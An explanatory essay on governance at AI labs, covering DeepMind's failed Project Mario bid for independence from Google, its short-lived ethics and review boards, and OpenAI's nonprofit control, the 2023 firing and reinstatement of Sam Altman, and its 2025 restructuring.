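# Governance lessons from DeepMind's Project Mario, compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

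## What was Project Mario, and why could DeepMind not bind Google?

Project Mario was an attempt by the leaders of DeepMind, a London artificial intelligence company, to win a governance structure that would keep its owner, Google, from controlling powerful AI alone. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. They sold the company to Google in 2014. In 2015 they began trying to regain some independence, and they kept trying for most of the decade without success. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, which Google DeepMind (2023) presented to staff as a way to speed up progress. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the merged lab's chairman, and he also became chief scientist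 of Google's parent company, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

### Who controls a company

DeepMind became a wholly owned subsidiary when Google bought it, which made Google its only shareholder. Shareholders elect a company's directors and can remove those who defy them. The directors, in turn, appoint the chief executive and can dismiss one who defies them. When a company has many shareholders, removing a director requires winning a vote among them, but Google could replace DeepMind's directors whenever it liked.

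Formal control is a legal right to decide, such as the right to appoint or remove directors. Practical leverage is the ability to force a decision without that right, through staff, money or computing power. A chief scientist whose whole team would resign in protest has leverage, possibly a lot of it, but no formal control.

Founders who want a company to serve something besides its owners can choose from a few legal forms. The best known in the United States is the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Because the owners still choose the directors, this form offers little protection against a single determined owner, and DeepMind's founders looked for something stronger.

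### From the sale to the last term sheet

Most of the known detail about Project Mario comes from Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), especially the excerpt that Colossus magazine published in March 2026. The founders cooperated with Mallaby, and Hassabis alone spoke with him for more than thirty hours, according to the publisher, Penguin Random House. Mallaby therefore had excellent access to the side that lost the negotiation.

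Parmy Olson's reporting is the best check on it. Olson was the first to report that DeepMind had tried to spin out of Google, in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021, and she expanded on this in her book *Supremacy* (2024). She and Mallaby agree on the main events, but they probably relied on some of the same people, since a secret negotiation has few participants. A 2019 article in The Economist's magazine 1843 covers the safeguards DeepMind obtained at the sale, and is more useful for the events of 2014 than for the later talks.

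In 2014 the founders were short of money. Large technology companies were offering DeepMind's engineers two or three times what it could pay them, as Olson told the podcast Keen On America in November 2024, and Hassabis concluded that DeepMind would not reach AGI without a rich backer. Facebook offered $800 million. The founders also wanted an ethics board with some independent members, which would have legal control of AGI once DeepMind built it. Mark Zuckerberg refused, and the founders turned Facebook down. Google offered $650 million and accepted the board. On Olson's figures, then, DeepMind's shareholders passed up $150 million for a promise of oversight. (The board met in 2015 and never gained the control that the founders had in mind.)

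A second chance came in 2015, when Google reorganised itself under a new parent company, Alphabet. Some of its ventures became separate companies inside the group, including the self-driving car company Waymo and the life sciences company Verily. DeepMind's founders heard that DeepMind could have the same status. The idea of a 3-3-3 board came up during this restructuring. It would have three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independent directors, who would be neither employees nor representatives of the owners.

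A majority on a 3-3-3 board is five votes out of nine. If Alphabet and DeepMind disagreed, each side's three members would need two of the three independent directors to win, so the independents would decide. But if Alphabet still owned all the shares, it could dismiss the independents after the first vote it disliked and appoint more agreeable ones. A 3-3-3 board therefore also needs a rule about who may change the board, and the owner must not be able to alter that rule.

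By 2016 the negotiators had a term sheet, a short document listing the main points of a deal, which lawyers then turn into full contracts. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive the year before, objected that AI was core to Google. His objection was understandable, because he expected AI to be part of every Google product. Alphabet could set up a self-driving car company at arm's length without affecting the search engine, but it could not separate AI from Google in the same way.

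The founders responded by preparing to leave. They planned to raise $5 billion from outside investors, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion of it. Lawyers and bankers spent three years pushing Google to let DeepMind leave, according to the summary of Mallaby's book in Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026).

In June 2017 the founders told their staff about the new design, which they called a global interest company. Olson says they announced it at a retreat in Scotland, to which DeepMind had flown its entire workforce. The company would have no shareholders and pay no dividends, and a charter would bind it. Suleyman said in a 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours that it was to be a company limited by guarantee, a British form that charities often use. Such a company has members instead of shareholders, and each member promises to pay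 a small fixed sum if the company fails. The charter would contain an ethics and safety mission for the development of AGI and oblige the company to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions. DeepMind could also spend a large part of its income on scientific and social projects. The founders wanted senior former politicians on the board, and Olson says they were approaching people such as Barack Obama and Al Gore.

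This proposal was much more radical than the 3-3-3 board, which would have rearranged the directors and could have left Google as the owner. A global interest company would have no owner. As a company limited by guarantee, it would give its members the votes that shareholders otherwise hold. Much would therefore depend on who the members were, but Google would no longer be the only one with a vote.

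Google's lawyers then sent back redlines, or marked changes to the draft contract, that removed the independence the founders had announced to their staff.

The talks continued, and the most generous offer came in 2018, when a new term sheet committed Google to fund an independent DeepMind with $15 billion over ten years. Olson's sources told her that Google had signed it, and she compares the money to an endowment. The offer averaged $1.5 billion a year, more than twice DeepMind's 2019 loss of £477 million (around $660 million), the highest it had reported by then.

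The deal never closed, and Hassabis told DeepMind's staff so on a video call in late April 2021. Olson was unsure in her 2024 interview whether this happened in April 2020 or April 2021, but coverage of her original report supports the later date. The Verge's *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, published in May 2021, says DeepMind told its staff "late last month", and Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) mentions the video call. Google may well have decided much earlier, since Mallaby's chronology has the project over by about the end of the decade. Olson says most of the staff were very disappointed. A DeepMind spokesperson confirmed to The Verge that the company had "discussed and explored different structures within the Alphabet group" over the years.

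### Why DeepMind could not compel Google

Google's advantage began with its ownership of DeepMind's shares. DeepMind is a British company, and under the UK Companies Act 2006 shareholders can remove a director by a simple majority vote, whatever the company has promised that director. Founders can try to guard against this by writing protective rules into a company's articles, its internal constitution, and the Act permits "entrenched" rules that are harder than usual to change. But all the shareholders acting together can rewrite even an entrenched rule. In a wholly owned subsidiary like DeepMind, the parent is the only shareholder, so Google could have repealed any rule that DeepMind adopted for itself.

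The founders could have left DeepMind, and its staff could have resigned, but Google employed the staff, so nobody could transfer the team to a new organisation without Google's agreement. Non-compete clauses in their contracts restricted them from doing the same work for a rival. English courts enforce such clauses only as far as they find them reasonable, so the clauses would probably have delayed that work rather than prevented it, but even a delay would have been damaging in a field that moves this fast. Google also held the intellectual property, so a new company would have had to start without DeepMind's code or unpublished research results.

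The remaining route was a contract in which Google limited its own rights. A parent company can do this by signing a binding agreement with outsiders, transferring some of its shares to them, or giving up its shares altogether, as the global interest company required. All of these require the parent's consent, so Google could decline DeepMind's request at any point before the final signature.

Google could back out even after signing a term sheet. Term sheets do not usually bind the parties to complete the deal, and English courts generally will not enforce an agreement to agree. A parent company's promise to its subsidiary also gives very little protection unless someone outside the group can enforce it. If the term sheet did contain an enforceable promise to DeepMind, DeepMind would have had to sue its own parent, and Google could have immediately replaced the directors who would decide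 whether to sue.

### The leverage Hassabis did not use

Without formal control, DeepMind had to rely on what leverage it had. Its scientists were among the most sought-after in the industry, and according to Olson they loved the plan. A credible threat that most of them would leave together would have endangered much of what Google had paid for. Hoffman's pledge showed that at least one investor would put serious money behind such a move. Hassabis was also close to Larry Page, the Google co-founder who ran Alphabet until December 2019. By Olson's account, Page protected DeepMind's independence for years because he trusted Hassabis.

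Hassabis never carried out the threat, probably in part because of the finances. At DeepMind's 2019 rate of loss, Hoffman's $1 billion would have lasted about eighteen months. The full $5 billion would have lasted seven or eight years, but only Hoffman's share was firmly pledged. Neither estimate includes the cost of rebuilding what Google owned or AI research's growing need for computing power. Google's money had let DeepMind's researchers work for years without worrying much about revenue. If Hassabis had walked out, he would have had to worry about money again, which he had sold the company to avoid.

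Hassabis's ambitions also made a threat to leave less credible. Mallaby told Axios that the "classic criticism" of him is that he is consumed with winning the race and with being the person who brings AI to the world. Someone with those ambitions would lose a lot by leaving the best-funded laboratory in the field, and Google's executives had known him long enough to work this out. Google also had other researchers to fall back on, since it ran a separate AI research organisation alongside DeepMind, as 9to5Google noted in 2019.

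Delay also helped Google, because the staff had a good reason to stay while a deal seemed close, and Google owned whatever they invented in the meantime.

### Was failure inevitable?

Hassabis and Suleyman now both describe the talks as futile. They took part, so their view deserves weight. But it is also a comfortable view for them, because if nothing could have worked, neither has to wonder whether he negotiated badly or gave up too soon. Hassabis stayed and rose to lead Google's AI work. Suleyman left DeepMind in 2019 for a policy job at Google and later went to run AI at Microsoft.

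Suleyman's own earlier account was different. He told 80,000 Hours in 2023 that "power doesn't want" outside oversight, but he blamed the end of the global interest company on a particular piece of bad luck. Google had set up an external ethics council in 2019, and it fell apart within about a week amid a dispute over one of its members. Suleyman said Alphabet's executives expected the same from an independent DeepMind and "got cold feet", which suggests they had been willing to go ahead until then.

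In 2018 Google signed a term sheet offering DeepMind independence and $15 billion, more than it needed to offer if it only wanted to stall. It seems more likely that some senior people at Google wanted the deal but lost to others who opposed it. Still, nothing in the public record rules out that Google signed only to keep valuable staff happy for another year or two.

Mallaby's account fits this reading. One of the Google executives who backed the plan happened to leave, and the plan lost support it needed. Page, another backer, left at the end of 2019. *Book review*, a LessWrong review of Mallaby's book, adds that Google's founders were by then too inactive to offset Pichai's focus on the nearer term. Pichai had objected since 2016. According to Olson's 2021 report, Google finally told DeepMind that independence made no sense after all the money Google had spent. But Google had already spent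 a great deal by 2018, when it signed, and the main change since then was that fewer people were left to argue for the plan.

So "futile" seems too strong. DeepMind could not have forced the outcome, but it came fairly close to being given it.

The founders probably had their best chance to bind Google before Project Mario began. Until the sale closed in 2014, DeepMind's shareholders had formal control because they could refuse to sell. They could have made the sale conditional on giving outside trustees a special share with the right to appoint some of the directors, or on a right to buy the company back if Google broke its promises. These terms would have given someone outside Google a claim that a court could enforce.

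Google might not have accepted them. Zuckerberg had walked away over the ethics board alone, and DeepMind was losing engineers to richer rivals, so it could not hold out for long. The founders may also have believed they already had what they needed. According to Futurism's summary, the 1843 article reported that the safeguards agreed at the sale could keep AGI in the hands of Hassabis and his team. The Verge adds that the ethics board was supposed to own any AGI that DeepMind created. If that clause existed as described, it was weak because it would apply only once somebody had established that a system was AGI, and until then Google owned everything DeepMind built. The founders spent years negotiating for a replacement, which suggests they did not trust it much.

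Even if the 2018 deal had closed, DeepMind would have remained vulnerable to pressure from Google. Google would have given up its right to choose the directors, but it would have provided $1.5 billion a year to a laboratory with no comparable income of its own. Without a board seat, it could still have influenced DeepMind by delaying a payment or hinting that it might not fund an eleventh year.

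## What became of DeepMind's ethics boards and its influence inside Google?

DeepMind's founders wanted independence from Google, but they and Google also tried the more modest step of having outsiders review DeepMind's work. They set up three review bodies between the 2014 sale and 2019, none of which lasted.

### The board promised at the sale

The founders demanded an independent ethics board of technologists and ethicists, according to *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the rivalries behind the AI industry. They also made the sale conditional on nobody using DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

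Hodson reported in *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in 1843 magazine, that the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale. Senior barristers in London had drafted it, and Hodson's source considered it a solid legal basis for the board's control of AGI.

DeepMind never published the names of the board's members. Another source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it, which would make it less independent than the board Metz and colleagues describe. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before the sale, hosted the first meeting on 14 August 2015 in a conference room next to his office at SpaceX. Larry Page also attended. He and Musk had fallen out about a month earlier over whether AI would destroy humanity. By the end of the year, Musk had helped to found OpenAI, a competitor to DeepMind.

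It isn't clear when the board ended. Hodson still wrote about it in the present tense in 2019, but DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement.

On paper, this board had more power than either of the two that came later, because it would have controlled the technology. But it had nothing to block until AGI arrived. After the sale, Google also owned DeepMind, the other party to the contract, so the two companies could presumably have agreed to cancel it.

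### The panel that reviewed DeepMind Health

In February 2016 DeepMind launched a health division under Mustafa Suleyman. Its main product was Streams, an app that warned doctors and nurses when a hospital patient was at risk of acute kidney injury. Streams needed confidential patient records from the National Health Service (NHS), so Suleyman set up a panel of outsiders to review the division's work. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) listed nine members in its first annual report. They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet, and Julian Huppert, a former member of parliament who chaired the panel.

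The panel had a lot of freedom. According to its second report (DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel, 2018), members signed no non-disclosure agreements and could hire experts of their choosing at DeepMind's expense. DeepMind required only that they publish a report every year. They commissioned a legal opinion on DeepMind's use of patient data and a security audit, which found minor vulnerabilities that DeepMind dealt with. They also asked DeepMind to publish its future contracts with public bodies, and it put the next two hospital agreements on its website. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, told the Science Media Centre that other companies handling sensitive data should do the same.

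But the panel could not stop a project, and DeepMind controlled who sat on it. Under rules the panel agreed with DeepMind, the chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new reviewers, and DeepMind's head of applied AI, the post Suleyman held, would make the final decision. The reviewers signed a pledge but otherwise had no contract.

One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017. People familiar with the episode told Hodson that Bracken thought the panel was more window-dressing than oversight. He had asked Suleyman to give the reviewers the accountability and powers of non-executive directors, and Suleyman had scoffed. DeepMind said it had "no recollection" of this. Huppert replied that the panel was "more radical governance" than Bracken had expected, because its members could speak openly. He had a point, since company directors usually have to keep what they learn confidential,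 but directors also vote on what the company does.

The reviewers recognized their own weakness. In June 2018 they asked how far DeepMind Health could "insulate itself against Alphabet instructing them in the future" to do something it had promised not to do, and whether a new chief executive could undo what the current managers had agreed. Many of the commitments went further than the law required, so the law would not preserve them. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind Health look for ways to make its public promises reliable even if its leaders changed or its owners decided otherwise.

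DeepMind Health replied the same month in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). King thanked the panel for "holding us to account" and promised progress on the business model, patient involvement and data governance, and more clarity about the contracts with hospitals. But he offered nothing that would stop Alphabet from overriding DeepMind.

Alphabet's plans for the division became public five months later, on 13 November 2018, when *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. The partner hospitals had three days' notice, according to documents that Hodson cites. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported that DeepMind scrapped the panel on the grounds that it focused too much on the UK to suit an international business.

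Suleyman had written in 2016 that patient data would never be linked to Google accounts, products or services, and critics thought he had now broken his word. DeepMind answered that no hospital contract had moved to Google and that none would without the hospital's consent. The hospitals could hold DeepMind to this because they had signed contracts. The Information Commissioner, Britain's privacy regulator, had powers under data protection law and expected the safeguards from its audits to stay in place. The panel had no contractual or legal power, so DeepMind could close it without asking anyone.

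### Google's council of 2019

Google announced its own outside body, the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, on 26 March 2019. Walker (2019), in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI*, named eight members, all chosen by Google. They included the philosopher Luciano Floridi, the former US diplomat William Burns and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. The council was to meet four times that year and offer "diverse perspectives to inform our work", but it had no power to approve or reject anything.

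ATEAC might still have been useful. The computer scientist Joanna Bryson, another member, expected to spend a full day of the first meeting testing Google's draft policy on facial recognition. That was at least a quarter of the time Google wanted from members, according to *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019). The people she spoke to at Google seemed deeply worried about what the technology could do.

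The meeting never happened. 9to5Google reported that more than two thousand Google employees signed a petition to remove James over her comments about transgender people and her organisation's scepticism about climate change. The privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti resigned from the council. Another member ran a drone company, which revived concerns about military work, according to AFP's *Google scraps artificial intelligence ethics board*. On 4 April, nine days after the announcement, Google closed the council by adding a note to the top of its original blog post.

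### Were the outsiders to blame?

Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Page, thinks that outsiders on such boards serve their own reputations, and Mallaby agrees in his biography of Hassabis. There is some evidence for this. Acquisti left the council during a public row, and Bracken stopped lending his name to a panel he considered decorative. People who accept these positions are usually well known, and a scandal at the company could damage their reputations.

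However, DeepMind had asked for critics. Suleyman and King (2017) said in *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health* that they had picked people "who could be angry and critical". Google told Bryson it had chosen the council's members partly because they were likely to be forceful and say exactly what they thought. It seems unfair to recruit people for their bluntness and then treat it as vanity.

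The panel wasn't especially blunt either. The reviewers pressed DeepMind about Alphabet in their 2018 report, but they also wrote that they did not believe DeepMind Health had a hidden agenda, and they praised its plans to publish its algorithms. Reviewers who mainly wanted attention would probably have been harsher. Bryson publicly defended her decision to stay on Google's council, although resigning would have been the easier way to protect her reputation.

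Vanity is also a poor explanation for how these bodies ended. Google's health reorganisation ended the panel, and a revolt by Google staff ended the council before its members had reviewed anything. The 2015 board best supports Brin's view, since Musk later started a rival, but his quarrel with Page and his anger at losing DeepMind to Google seem to have motivated him more than concern for his reputation.

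A company can deal with outsiders' poor motives by choosing them better and giving them legal duties. Bracken's proposal would have partly done this, because non-executive directors must act in the company's interests and their votes count. Google, as the only shareholder, could still have dismissed them, but removing directors who were doing their job is more awkward than closing an advisory panel. Whatever their motives, reviewers are only advisers as long as the company they review can disband them.

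### Hassabis's case for a seat at the table

Hassabis came to think that his own presence at Google was worth more than any board, and the reasons Mallaby records deserve serious consideration.

A board might fail in a crisis, when people would need it most. OpenAI's directors had full legal authority to fire Sam Altman in 2023, but within days of firing him they agreed to reinstate him. Nobody can test a board against an emergency in advance, and part-time outsiders may have only a few hours to understand a technical dispute before deciding it.

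Hassabis also thinks that bright lines drawn years ahead will turn out to be in the wrong place. Under DeepMind's sale agreement, for example, the Ethics Board was to take control of AGI, but in September 2026 Shane Legg still thought it premature to say that AGI had arrived (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). By then Google had built its AI into products with billions of users and licensed it to the US military. On Legg's view, the clause would not yet have applied to any of this.

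His last reason is that the negotiations themselves could erode trust. The founders were asking for a "trustless" structure, one that would work even if the two sides did not trust each other. But asking for this signals that you expect the other side to betray you, and years of arguing over the terms can use up whatever goodwill there was, which was one of the few things DeepMind had. On this view, Hassabis did better to stop bargaining, earn the trust of Google's leaders and be present when they decided how to use AGI.

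Suleyman has reached a similar verdict. Mallaby's is mixed, and he relayed to Axios the criticism that Hassabis is consumed with winning the race. That criticism matters because having a role in Google's decisions protects a commitment only if the person in that role still wants to keep the commitment when doing so requires sacrifices. He also has to remain in the role, which is Google's decision.

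### What the seat was worth

The 2023 merger of DeepMind with Google Brain is the best evidence for Hassabis's approach. He told staff that the new unit needed to work faster, collaborate more closely and simplify its decisions. The merger put him in charge of both of Google's main AI labs instead of just one. Google would have been very unlikely to give that job to a founder who had walked out in 2017 or fought the company in public.

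The merger also ended most of the separation that Hassabis had once tried to protect. DeepMind's researchers would now work "in close collaboration" with Google's product teams. Google DeepMind got a new Scientific Board to oversee the progress and direction of research, but it was an internal body under Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Hassabis's deputies. Hassabis had more authority over Google's AI than ever, and it came entirely from his position in Google's management.

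Google's policy on weapons tested that authority. In 2018, after staff protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed the promise in February 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). Hassabis co-wrote the blog post presenting the new principles, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security.

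In April 2026 Google went further and let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. OpenAI, Microsoft and others signed similar deals, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions. Google DeepMind builds Gemini, so the deal is very hard to reconcile with the founders' 2014 condition that nobody use DeepMind's technology for military purposes.

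More than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Alex Turner, a researcher on DeepMind's safety team, spent months trying to make the lab keep its commitment against autonomous weapons, and resigned in June when he failed. *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026) describes his attempts, which included approaching both Hassabis and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. In a comment under the post, Turner said his impression was that Dean had opposed the deal, though not firmly, and that Hassabis had been "on-board while convincing himself it was the right thing".

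Turner opposed the deal and was guessing at other people's motives, so he may have misjudged Hassabis. But if Hassabis privately objected, Google overruled him on one of the two conditions he had set when he sold the company. If he agreed with the deal, he no longer wanted to keep that promise, so his influence could not protect it.

Hassabis could fairly answer that the weapons ban was the kind of fixed rule he had warned about, set in 2014 for a world that has since changed. He may be right, but the people who decided the ban was out of date worked for the company that stood to gain from dropping it. An independent board with a vote might also have agreed to change the rule, but Google would have had to persuade it first.

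Some staff in London sought leverage through a union instead. Their drive, launched in May 2026, was the first formal attempt to unionise a frontier AI lab, according to Nolan. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service.

On 5 August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, a change Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Nobody else became chief executive, and Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai. In a memo to staff quoted by Axios, Hassabis said he wanted time to "focus on the big picture and help influence what is to come".

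Google describes this as an expanded role. A spokesperson told Nolan that Hassabis would concentrate on science and long-term strategy, that he and much of the leadership would stay in London, and that DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. But three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, where Kavukcuoglu works, and that the lab was losing some of its independence without a chief executive of its own. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Another said that Google had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time.

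Three anonymous engineers can't speak for the whole lab, and they spoke in a week when many of their colleagues were upset. Still, the undisputed facts mostly support their account. The person who runs Google's AI lab day to day now answers directly to Pichai, who had opposed DeepMind's independence since 2016. Hassabis may well have a wider range of subjects to think about, but as a chairman who has handed over operations, he has to persuade the people in charge of them to hold back a model, which a chief executive can do on his own authority unless somebody overrules him.

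The decision came after Gemini 3.5 Pro, Google's next large model, had missed several release dates and prominent researchers had left for OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis says the decision was his own. If commercial trouble contributed to it, then his influence at Google depended partly on how well the company was competing in AI, and he would be most likely to lose that influence when Google was under pressure to move faster.

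In September 2026 Google DeepMind launched the DeepMind Institute, which publishes essays about AGI and its risks, with Hassabis, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika as directors. When it launched, Legg told the Financial Times that a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow the release of frontier models was "worth considering". The institute may persuade people, but it has no say over what Google releases. As Constantin notes, it tells readers that its essays "should not be read as Google's official view".

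## Did OpenAI's nonprofit control work better?

OpenAI was a charity before it had any investors, whereas DeepMind already had an owner when its founders negotiated for independence. OpenAI's founders incorporated it in Delaware in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. A nonprofit of this kind has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. OpenAI's directors also chose their own successors, so nobody outside the board could vote them out. When OpenAI later took investors' money, it did so through a company that the nonprofit controlled.

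### From charity to capped profit

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations would ever pay for the computing power they needed. They discussed adding a for-profit company and quarrelled over who would control it. Elon Musk, who gave $38 million in the early years, and Sam Altman both wanted to be chief executive, as Ortutay (2026) reported in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*. Altman later testified that Musk's attempts to gain more control had worried him, because the founders did not want AGI "under the control of any one person". Musk says that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, turned a charity into a moneymaking business behind his back. Musk left the board in 2018 and stopped giving. He had no legal right to take charge, so the charity stayed independent of him, but it lost one of its main donors.

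In 2019 OpenAI set up a capped-profit company, which limited investors' returns and gave any excess to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return at most $1 billion. If it would otherwise have returned $3 billion, the nonprofit would get the other $2 billion, but if it returned $600 million, the investor would keep everything. The cap therefore mattered only if OpenAI became enormously profitable, and until then investors had the usual reasons to want more profit. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, noted in 2025 that the size of the cap was not transparent.

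The contracts also favoured the charity. OpenAI advised investors to regard their money "in the spirit of a donation", and the partnership agreement ranked the charitable purpose above profit, according to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 Harvard Law Review chapter. Commercial licences would not cover AGI, and the nonprofit's board would decide when OpenAI had built it. DeepMind's founders had wanted something similar from Google. At OpenAI, the board with this power also governed the company in the meantime.

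### Five days in November 2023

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes what happened when OpenAI's board used its power. The board had six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the outsiders fired Altman, announcing that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". They also removed Brockman as chairman. They wanted him to stay on as president, but he quit that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to Brockman, she was the only manager who had known in advance.

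By Saturday, the board was under pressure from investors and staff and reportedly wanted both men back. On Sunday it appointed a different interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, who had run the streaming service Twitch.

On Monday Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor and its supplier of computing power, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. Nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, even Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated the two men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. They also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and press reports said the firing put the sale in doubt.

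Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced a deal. Altman returned as chief executive and Brockman as president. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, joined by Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary.

The board's formal control worked as its founders intended. Four directors dismissed Sam Altman, one of the industry's most prominent executives, without asking an investor, which nobody at DeepMind could have done to Sundar Pichai. Because no shareholder could remove the directors, Altman's supporters needed their agreement to end the crisis. In return, the directors got a new board that excluded Altman and Brockman and commissioned an investigation into the firing.

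But the threat of a mass resignation gave Altman enough leverage to reverse the board's decision to fire him. Hassabis could have made the same threat to Google, but he had no backer who could replace its money and computers. Altman had Microsoft, which also had a licence to much of OpenAI's technology, so his team would not have had to start from nothing.

The effect outlasted the crisis because the replacement directors gained the power to choose later ones. Altman was back on the board by March 2024. His supporters had used leverage to change who held formal control, without having to challenge the board's legal rights.

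### Did the directors simply handle it badly?

A simpler explanation for the board's defeat is that the directors were unprepared. They accused Altman of dishonesty without publishing an example, gave their largest investor almost no warning, and named two interim chief executives in three days. In their letter, staff attacked the directors' competence. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their authority. It also found that they had hurried, without a full inquiry, and had not expected to destabilise the company.

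The directors may have had a better case than they made. Ortutay reports that several witnesses, including Toner and McCauley, described concerns about Altman's truthfulness at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit. If the directors had given employees that evidence in 2023, some might have hesitated before signing.

But the directors acted in secret because consulting Microsoft or senior staff carried a serious risk that Altman would hear of it and organise against them first. The employees who signed the letter rejected the argument that OpenAI was moving too fast to be safe, so a fuller explanation along those lines might not have won them over.

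Better preparation would probably have improved the board's chances, perhaps by a lot. But OpenAI would still have run on Microsoft's computers, and most of its staff would still have lost money if the company collapsed, so the board would have had to persuade people who had financial reasons to disagree.

It is also unclear how much the dispute concerned safety. One source told the press at the time of a clash between Altman's commercial ambitions and the nonprofit mission, but WilmerHale found that worries about product safety had not driven the decision. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors cannot oversee safety if they cannot trust what the chief executive tells them.

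### The theory of drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* attributes the weakness to the governance structure. It takes the term "amoral drift" from the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who used it to describe how public companies tend to drop their social commitments over time.

In Hart and Zingales's model, a bidder offers to buy a company and raise its profits by doing something harmful. Many shareholders would rather the company avoided the harm, but each owns too few shares to affect the outcome, so they accept the offer. Directors who want to keep control expect this and adopt the harmful policy themselves before any bidder appears. Hart and Zingales therefore suggest taking power away from shareholders, for example by giving it to a board like a charitable foundation's.

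OpenAI had done roughly that, but the Harvard chapter argues that it guarded against the wrong people. To attract scarce researchers and obtain expensive computing power, OpenAI gave employees and Microsoft large stakes in its future profits. The chapter calls them "superstakeholders". They could not vote out the directors, but they could withdraw the labor and computing power that OpenAI needed to survive. The chapter concludes that a lab must restrain everyone it pays in equity, and it predicts that governance tools "will continue to fail" at OpenAI and Anthropic.

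The theory fits November 2023 well, but that is only one episode, and employees may have had motives other than money, such as liking Altman or being angry at the board for not explaining itself. The theory would have better support if staff with little equity had been much less willing to sign the letter, but nearly everyone signed, so the signatures can't be used to determine whether equity made a difference.

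The law professors Fan and Nguyen are also sceptical. They call these structures "conflict-laden" and ask whether companies that write a public purpose into their governance neglect the ordinary work of governing. In a typical start-up, investors take board seats and help to hire and fire managers. OpenAI's investors had no vote in a decision that endangered their money, so they fought it from outside. Fan and Nguyen want legislators to amend corporate law to require a safety committee on every AI start-up's board.

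A law would stop a company from abolishing such a committee when it became inconvenient, as DeepMind abolished its health panel. Such a law would not have saved OpenAI's directors, who lost even though they already had more power than any committee.

### The 2025 recapitalisation

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The for-profit would become a public benefit corporation, and the nonprofit would receive shares in exchange and spend the proceeds on separate charitable projects. OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to raise money. Campaigners, including former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop it. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control.

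The two states accepted a revised plan in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, with shares in the new company worth about $130 billion. Its stake was about 26 percent, according to San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General*, and it will receive more if the company reaches a valuation milestone. The profit cap ended, so an investor whose $10 million stake grows to $3 billion now keeps all of it, and the Foundation profits only through its own shares.

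The Foundation holds a special class of shares, Class N, so its control does not depend on that 26 percent. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), these shares give it the sole right to appoint the company's directors. It can also remove them, though the memorandum does not describe that power as exclusive. The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or create most new kinds of voting shares.

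On safety and security matters, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual duty of a public benefit corporation's directors to balance competing interests. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all its meetings.

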